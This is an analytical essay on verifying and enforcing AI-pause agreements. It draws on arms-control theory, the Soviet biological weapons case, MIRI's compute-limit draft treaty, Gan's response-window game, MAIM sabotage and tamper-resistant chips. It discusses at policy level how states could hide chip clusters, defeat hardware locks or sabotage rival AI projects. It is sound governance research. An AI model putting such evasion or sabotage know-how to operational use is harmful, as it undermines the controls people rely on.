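Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely limit their arms because of what inspectors would learn besides whether a state is complying. A visit to a military base may show that it contains no forbidden weapons, but it may also show how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state that wants to prove it is complying could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and this would cost little compared with an arms race.

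In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it, though similar results hold if both can arm. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring notices the attempt with probability τ. The first state keeps an agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − k.

Here V is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, G is how much better it is to be newly armed than to suffer the punishment for cheating, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, since the other state learns of the arming if it succeeds or if monitoring detects it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The faster a state can arm, and the more it would gain, the better the monitoring has to be. For example, an agreement that allows a state no nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than one that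 allows it a hundred, because a few secret weapons would make a much bigger difference to a state that otherwise has none.

This condition sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites can meet it, the states can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, which also has to meet a security requirement. The inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or start arming with that knowledge, than keep the agreement.

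The numerical prisoner's dilemma illustrates both limits. Suppose that inspections detect cheating with probability x, and that the secrets they reveal raise the inspecting state's payoff from returning to an open race from 3 to 3 + 5x. That state prefers the agreement, worth 6, as long as x is below 0.6. Deterring cheating requires x to be above 0.4, so any value between 0.4 and 0.6 works. If the secrets are worth twice as much, the upper limit drops to 0.3, and no level of inspection works because deterrence still requires more than 0.4.

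Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would notice cheating at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement. But this assumes that keeping the agreement does not slow the response. A state that has closed its own laboratories may need months to restart them, and in a race with a finishing line, that delay could make it lose.

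### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations over arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the security office had concealed the programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and relied on the office to protect his life. He had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors'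 latest request would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted them in full and avoided the war. The recordings support their account of why Iraq obstructed the inspectors, but it is less certain that an American government that wanted Saddam gone would have settled for disarmament.

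Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, which had worked in Germany after 1919. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed this, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much through inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

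In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" because the missiles were small and mobile, and satellites could not keep track of them. The Soviet Union refused. The United States eventually realised that it could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants working on stealth technology. In the second round, it proposed continuous monitoring at only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

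The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This makes the INF case weaker evidence, because Gorbachev by then wanted an agreement for other reasons, and a leader who wants an agreement may decide that inspections are less dangerous. The new sensor is better evidence because it reduced what inspectors could learn, regardless of what anyone wanted to believe.

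Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it not to leak, and the CIA's use of the UN inspections in Iraq has made that harder.

### Civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the conflict between inspecting enough and revealing too much is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, so they look at two more specific properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

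| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States let them in because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. Satellites are a harder case because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and because by the 1980s armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time.

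The two studies, both co-written by Vaynman, give different reasons why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos while space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states can sometimes make an agreement easier to verify by changing how they build and deploy the technology it limits, without waiting for better sensors.

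Their data cover 24 technologies, which they classified themselves. Five fell into the dead zone at some point, and only one of those, biotechnology, has been the subject of a formal ban. They count the biotechnology case as support for their theory because the ban has no working means of verification.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, whatever other countries did, so it gave up little by signing.

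The Soviet Union signed too, and then expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work was done by an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which also made ordinary medical products. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether this was true. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

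Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own innocence. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their abandoned facilities in December 1991.

From 1995 to 2001, member states negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would put American biodefence work and trade secrets at risk without catching cheats. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections would have been too weak to meet the transparency requirement and too intrusive to meet the security requirement.

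### What inspectors could count in AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems look alike unless an inspector can examine their inner workings, and because AI is spreading through armies and economies. They suggest that states regulate what other states do with AI instead of what AI those states possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

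Katzke and Futerman apply the same two tests and reach the opposite conclusion. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. The disagreement arises partly because Vaynman and Volpe consider military AI in general, while Katzke and Futerman consider one enormous project, which states could ban without restricting the software in a drone. But the companies closest to such a project also sell AI to millions of customers, and the same chips can serve those customers or train a more powerful system. Inspectors might therefore find it easier to locate the project than to separate it from ordinary business.

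The most detailed proposal for checking is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and only a few factories can make them. The main provisions are:

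- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.
- Each state registers its clusters within 120 days and updates the register at least every 90 days.
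- Inspectors track new chips from the factory until their installation in a declared facility.

The very largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use, but smaller ones are more difficult to find. The table shows the judgements of Scher and colleagues alongside the time a hidden cluster would need to reach the banned 10^24 operations, at the efficiency they assume.

| Hidden H100s | Could others find them? | Time to reach the limit |
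|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | Declaration not required | 2 years |

A secret cluster that may be impossible to find could therefore exceed the limit within two weeks. This would not necessarily be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they think dangerous, and 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. A run a hundred times larger, at 10^26 operations, would take 1,000 hidden chips more than three years.

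The margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, and 1,000 hidden chips could train it in five days. If AI speeds up research, as Amodei reports, this could happen sooner.

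### What they could not count

The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. This ban is much harder to check, because a new algorithm leaves no heat signature and fits on a memory stick. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. It helps that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet biological weapons programme also employed tens of thousands of people, and its scale stayed secret for about fifteen years.

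Inspections of training runs would give away a lot, because a developer would have to show all its training code and data before a medium-sized run. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices and requires a log of what they see, but an expert could still remember a good idea. A register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see some benefit in this, since other states could more easily disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement. But a government that feared an attack would see the register as a reason not to sign.

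Scher and colleagues are willing to accept leaks and the loss of the American lead in order to avoid something worse. More secure chips could reduce these losses by reporting how they are being used, so that fewer inspectors would need to enter facilities. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could withstand tampering by a capable state. They think adapting existing chips might take only one to two years.

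Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies would publish most of their research secrets anyway, so inspectors in a declared laboratory would have little left to steal. The draft treaty would fix a ceiling on training and keep sensitive information among a small group of inspectors. Plan A lets computing power keep growing while it slows the progress of algorithms, so inspectors would have to track more chips every year. Publication also would not expose a hidden laboratory, which could use everyone else's research without publishing its own.

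The reader of the announcement who wanted strict limits on new research also wanted Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and their American counterparts in Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replied that strict limits on research would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Inspectors would then only have to look for objects they could count, but better algorithms would keep making each undeclared chip more dangerous.

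### Whether imperfect verification is enough

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they see the race as a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, inspectors only have to reassure each state that the other is probably holding back, rather than deter a rival that wants to cheat.

In the numerical stag hunt, a state needs to be 60% sure that the other is not racing. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, and inspectors who would catch a racing state 40% of the time find nothing. Its confidence rises to 62.5%, just above the threshold. If it starts out only 30% sure, the inspectors would have to be able to catch a racing state at least 71% of the time. In the corrected version of Katzke and Futerman's game, where the threshold is one ninth, a state starting at either level of confidence would need no inspections.

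That low threshold depends on their assumption that a state which holds back alone is only slightly worse off than one that races too. This assumption fits badly with their premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If holding back alone were worth −20 in the numerical stag hunt instead of 0.5, a state would have to be about 96% sure that its rival was holding back too. If it started out 50% sure, it would need inspectors who could catch a racing state more than 95% of the time.

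How well inspectors could detect a dangerous project depends on how many chips it needs. Satellites and power records might be enough to find one that needs 100,000 chips, but even Scher and colleagues do not know whether anyone would find one that needs 1,000.

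## Enforcement and the time left to respond

When one state finds that the other has broken an agreement, it has to ensure that the violator loses more than it gained from the breach. The simplest threat is to go back to racing, which can be enough if the two states expect to deal with each other for a long time.

### Resuming the race

Suppose the numerical prisoner's dilemma repeats every year with the same payoffs, and both states follow the grim trigger strategy, which means they race permanently after any breach. The discount factor δ now also reflects the chance that the contest will not last another year.

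A state that keeps its word gets C every year. A state that cheats gets T for one year and R in every year after that, which is worth (1 − δ)T + δR a year on average. Keeping its word is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With T = 8, C = 6 and R = 3, the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4. Even a rather impatient state would comply.

This assumes that the other state discovers the breach within a year. If the breach goes unseen for k years, the cheating state collects 8 in each of those years, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.4.

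| Years before discovery | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.94 |

The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for roughly fifteen years. With a lag of only five years, a state that discounts the future by 5% a year would comply only if it believed the contest had at least an 88% chance of continuing each year.

A threat to race forever after a breach is hard to believe, because once both states are racing again, each gets 3 and could get 6 if they made peace. A temporary punishment can also deter a breach. If the states race for one year and then restore the agreement, δ has to be at least 0.67. If they race for two years, 0.46 is enough, which is close to the 0.4 needed if the punishment is permanent. A short punishment also does less damage after a false alarm.

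Retaliation can also be in kind. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* gives the example of two states that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each would lose its own if it shot down the other's.

### When cheating can end the contest

Retaliation deters cheating by making later rounds worse for the cheat, but a state that has already won the race need not fear it. Suppose a cheat has a chance f of winning before the other state finds out, and that victory is worth 8 in every later year. A very patient state can expect about 8f + 3(1 − f) a year from cheating, which is more than the 6 it gets from complying if f is above 60%. If victory is worth 20 a year, f only has to be above about 18%.

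In an open-ended contest, patience always makes an agreement easier to enforce. In a race with a finishing line, patience also makes a permanent victory more valuable, and enforcement then depends on how much time is left to respond to a violation.

Some analysts think there is no such line in AI. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did, so a temporary lead will bring little reward. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the race as a marathon to spread AI through the economy instead of a sprint to invent AGI. If they are right, the threshold of 0.4 is a fair guide, and two patient states could enforce an agreement by ordinary retaliation.

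### A game with a response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds the response window into a game between a leader and a follower to test whether a pause like the five-year one in Plan A could hold.

In Gan's main example, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. They share control equally unless one of them breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

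- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan chose the inputs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the resulting dates are not forecasts.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower either accepts it or refuses and races. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance. Each country then either pauses or secretly advances. If only one advances, the monitors may find out before the response window closes, in which case the victim decides whether to restart its own programme. If it restarts, both countries receive the payoff R. If it stays paused, or learns of the breach too late, the cheat receives T and the victim receives S.

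The threat to restart has to be credible, meaning that the victim would want to carry it out. Once the victim discovers the breach, joint restraint is no longer possible. Restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so it restarts. More generally, restarting is better than waiting if the recovered control is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra danger combined. In the example, the recovered control is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while the extra development cost is 0.6 and the extra danger takes away 0.2.

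As in the inspection game, a country complies if the chance of timely detection is at least (T − C) / (T − R). Here the threshold is 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to find out and restart. Findings arrive at random. To have a 32% chance of one within w months, the monitors must produce them at an average monthly rate of

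ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w.

For a 12-month window, the required monthly rate is 0.032, or one finding every 31 months. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race (C − R), so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. A shorter window requires a higher rate, so the shortest window that still allows deterrence is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

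Deterrence that rests on a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time gives only modest protection, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government might want a 90% chance of catching it. With a 12-month window, this would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

### Why the window shrinks

A pause freezes what AI systems can do, but it need not freeze the number of chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, including during the pause, when it is used for serving customers and safety research. A follower that starts a secret programme in month 24 therefore has 16 times the computing power it had when the pause began. Returns to computing power diminish, so its own research is only about four times as fast, but that still lets it close the same gap sooner.

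| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, and the value of the agreement falls below that at month 18.9. Neither country has cheated by then and the leader is as far ahead as before, whereas in Powell's model the balance of power itself shifts. An inspectorate that needs ten months to uncover a secret programme would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

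The date moves a long way when Gan changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries can support the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
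| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8 it would end before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

Shared safety research helps because it makes joint restraint safer without making a breakout more attractive. Each country then gains more from the agreement and will pay for more monitoring.

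Stopping the growth in computing power would keep the time left to respond from shrinking, because a secret programme would have no more chips in month 24 than in month 1. This would be expensive, since the same chips serve customers. Plan A allows computing power to keep growing, so it would need another way to preserve that time.

### Near equals have less time

The follower in the main example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of its progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. A follower that does its own research does not slow down in this way. One with as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the critical window, so the agreement could not begin. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window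 would be 3.45 months and the agreement could begin.

If both countries are at the same level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Whether an agreement is possible, and for how long, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the example's monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, both countries can support an agreement until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

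Plans that would let China catch up might make the terms acceptable to Beijing, but parity would also leave each side less time to respond to a breakout. A lopsided race also weakens the agreement. If the leader expects 60% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from restraint and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

### Joint racing remains an equilibrium

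Even affordable monitoring does not guarantee that the countries will restrain themselves. A country that accepts the agreement but expects the other to cheat would still race, because with a 32% chance of timely detection, pausing would give it a payoff of about 0.73 before monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 for racing.

With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, which yields 0.032 findings a month, a country is indifferent between complying and cheating even when it is certain that the other will comply, so any doubt makes it prefer to race. If the two countries pay for monitoring that yields 0.040 findings a month, each needs to be only about 64% sure at the start of the pause that the other will comply. Two governments that distrust each other therefore have good reason to pay for more monitoring than the minimum.

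### What the model assumes away

In Gan's game, monitoring uses resources, but a country loses nothing when inspectors learn its secrets. Coe and Vaynman think the harm to security from such exposure is the main reason arms control is rare. If exposure lowered each country's payoff by 0.5, the critical window would rise from 6.89 to 10.3 months, and the agreement would fail just before month 6 instead of in month 18.9.

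The monitors also never raise a false alarm, and a country that cheats can't change its mind. The game covers a single round of decisions, so the countries can't renew or renegotiate the agreement. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, because each side would have more to lose.

The most questionable assumption is that a country loses its position once its rival overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass the paused leader. But the leader's research is so much faster that it still finishes the race first, in month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting. If only the finish matters, the follower's breakout is not decisive. The game therefore applies to races in which a temporary lead has value in itself, for instance because a country could use it as a weapon.

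### How long a leader can pause alone

Amodei thinks the democracies' lead gives them room to slow down first. In Gan's simulation, a leader that is six months ahead can stop completely for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Gan took both figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project rather than deriving the 12 months from data, then calculated how much the follower must depend on the leader for both to hold. If the follower could maintain its pace entirely through its own research, a six-month lead would allow a pause of only six months.

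In the simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27%, so an agreement adds little safety in the first year. But a joint pause preserves the leader's position and can continue, and extending it to 24 months cuts the risk to 7%.

These figures apply only if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the risk is 94% after the leader's pause and 79% after the 24-month joint pause.

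A leader that slows down alone can make matters worse. In the simulation, capping the monthly risk from the leader's systems raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up with dangerous systems of its own. A leader could gain some time by protecting its research or restricting the follower's hardware. In a simplified version of the model, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or the spread of knowledge to it adds about 0.6 months to the pause.

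### When the threat to race is empty

The danger that makes a pause attractive can also make the pause impossible to enforce. Suppose the risk from two racers in Gan's example is 60% instead of 40%. A victim that restarts after a breach gets 0.4 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.4, while one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. The victim would rather wait, and the cheat knows this. More monitoring doesn't help, because the victim would keep waiting even if it detected the breach. The threat to restart stops being credible once the risk from two racers exceeds about 53%. Above that level, waiting while the other side races has a higher payoff than racing too, so the game has become chicken.

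The example's risks are milder than those in Gan's simulation, where a race carries an 80% risk at the start. With the simulated risks, the leader's threat to restart is not credible for the first 6.1 months, so something else would have to hold the agreement together during that time. The threat becomes credible because safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. At the example's monitoring cost, both countries can then support the agreement until month 10.4.

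The threat to race also fails to enforce a pause when the risk is much lower. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but safety is worth less, and neither country will pay for enough monitoring after month 0.1. In Gan's model, the threat therefore works only if the risk is high enough that the countries want to avoid a race but low enough that they would still resume one.

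An automatic penalty would avoid this difficulty, because the victim would not have to decide anything. Patell and Guest consider a mechanism that degrades a state's AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure if the state breaks its commitment. The state could try to escape the penalty by training new AI systems without the mechanism. They suggest that discovering these systems could also trigger the penalty, but someone would still have to discover them in time.

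### Threats of sabotage

A state could also respond to a breakout by disabling the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading powers can already do this. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They dismiss a moratorium without such a threat: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

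The possible attacks form a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies learn what the rival is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt its training data or models.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of its data centres.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect a large project against attack and sabotage. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. One deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

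A threat of sabotage can be credible even when a threat to race is not. In the version of Gan's example in which two racers carry a 60% risk, the victim gets 0.6 if it waits. If sabotage were certain to stop the breakout and restore joint restraint, the victim would be back at 2.5, so it would attack if it expected the attack to bring it losses below 1.9. If sabotage worked only half the time, the limit would be 0.95. An attack that could start a nuclear war might well bring larger losses than that.

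Critics doubt that a state would know when to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the red line for MAIM. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), this is the last point at which anyone could react, and a rival could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

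Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Gan's simulation suggests that the time depends heavily on where the line is. In the simulation, full-speed progress from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months, but the second half of that progress takes only the last three.

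Another objection is that sabotage only delays a project. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. A short delay will hardly deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, so MIRI thinks the threat would have to extend to broader attacks, which are more dangerous.

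Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful because a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would make its intentions clear if it pressed on. This is a reasonable defence of using sabotage to slow a race, but a weaker defence of using it to enforce a pause, because a power that cheats and loses three months to sabotage may still be ahead of a rival that kept its word.

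*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. It lists earlier cases of sabotage, including the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. These cases were one-sided. Germany was already at war with the Allies, and North Korea could not do comparable damage to American nuclear forces. The cases show that states will sabotage a weaker rival or a wartime enemy, but they provide little evidence about how two nuclear powers at peace would act.

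In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM would make war more likely, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and both would watch each other's progress with near-paranoid intensity. In his view, nuclear deterrence worked because a state that struck first could not escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal response to a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of retaliation. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates the temptation to attack with or without MAIM, and that agreed rules would make it less dangerous.

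Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and protect those projects so that an attack would gain little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to rely on a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if fortification made projects immune to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to threaten them.

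The disagreement is largely about how suddenly a lead can become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps, so no single moment gives one side control. If so, a state can absorb a setback and recover. But if a lead could become decisive within months, resilience would not protect the country that was behind, and it would still have reason to attack.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's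 judgements, but even someone who thought each step was likely would not want to depend on all three. Delaney adds that such a stand-off would last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly developing superintelligence.

### Limits built into chips

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "joint off-switches", which would let states stop dangerous projects together without attacking anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes hardware that might make this possible. Each AI chip would carry an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to others what the chip had been doing, or block computations that broke agreed rules. If someone tried to open the casing, the device would disable itself.

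Proof of what a chip has done only improves detection, and the other state must still respond. A chip that refuses forbidden work stops the breach itself, so enforcement no longer depends on anyone's willingness to race or attack. But a state could still cheat by tampering with its chips or by secretly making chips without the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie assume that the threat of retaliation would deter detectable attempts. That threat is therefore still necessary, though the hardware can reduce the head start a cheating state gains before others respond.

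Gan's formula for equal rivals gives a rough idea of how much this could be worth. Suppose that a breakout becomes decisive after as much progress as full-speed research makes in its first 12 months, and that the cheat can secretly use only some of its chips:

| Share of its chips the cheat can use | Window at the start (months) | Window in month 24 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 19.0 | 7.0 |
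| 10% | 24.7 | 10.1 |
| 1% | 41.5 | 21.7 |

If the hardware stopped a cheating state from using three quarters of the chips, the window after two years would still be slightly longer than the critical 6.89 months. The last month in which both countries could support the agreement would move from month 12.4 to month 24.4. Even locks that a capable state could partly defeat would therefore be useful. But if a state found a flaw that unlocked every chip at once, the case in the top row would apply again, and the other side might be relying on a level of safety it no longer had.

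Many of the proposed safeguards aim to prevent such a flaw. States may fear that a rival has hidden a weakness in the design, as some people suspect the US National Security Agency of doing with two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor for every chip, and that the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, the chance of sampling at least one compromised chip would be only about 10% for a batch of 100 such chips and 63% for a batch of 1,000, while a batch of 10,000 would almost certainly have at least one chip in the sample.

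A few compromised chips matter more for some breaches than for others. A state needs many to train a leading model in secret, but only a few to modify or run an existing model against the rules. It may need just one to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Once it has the copy, it can run the model on ordinary chips, and locks on the remaining chips will not shorten its head start.

Locks also slow down a state responding to a breakout. If the leader's own chips are locked against training a new model, it has to unlock them before it can respond. In Gan's main example, each month the leader needs to restart brings the end of the agreement about four months closer. Letting either state release the locks alone would be quick, but it would also be the easiest way to cheat. Requiring the rival's consent would be useless once the rival had broken out. A neutral body could hold the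 key, provided both states trusted it to act within the few months that might be left.

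## Other states, companies and domestic politics

A neutral body holding the key would add a third player to the two-player game considered so far. Even without such a body, the nuclear race had more than two players. France built a bomb against Washington's wishes, and China tested one in 1964 after Moscow had withdrawn its help. Neither leading power acts as a single player, because the officials who negotiate a pact need votes or support at home, may soon be out of office, and depend on companies with plans of their own.

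### Groups just large enough to gain

If restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, states that never restrained themselves benefit too. Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can also supply a benefit of this kind, provided the members gain enough from each other's efforts to make up for what everyone else fails to contribute. Many scholars in the 1980s thought that only one dominant state could do so.

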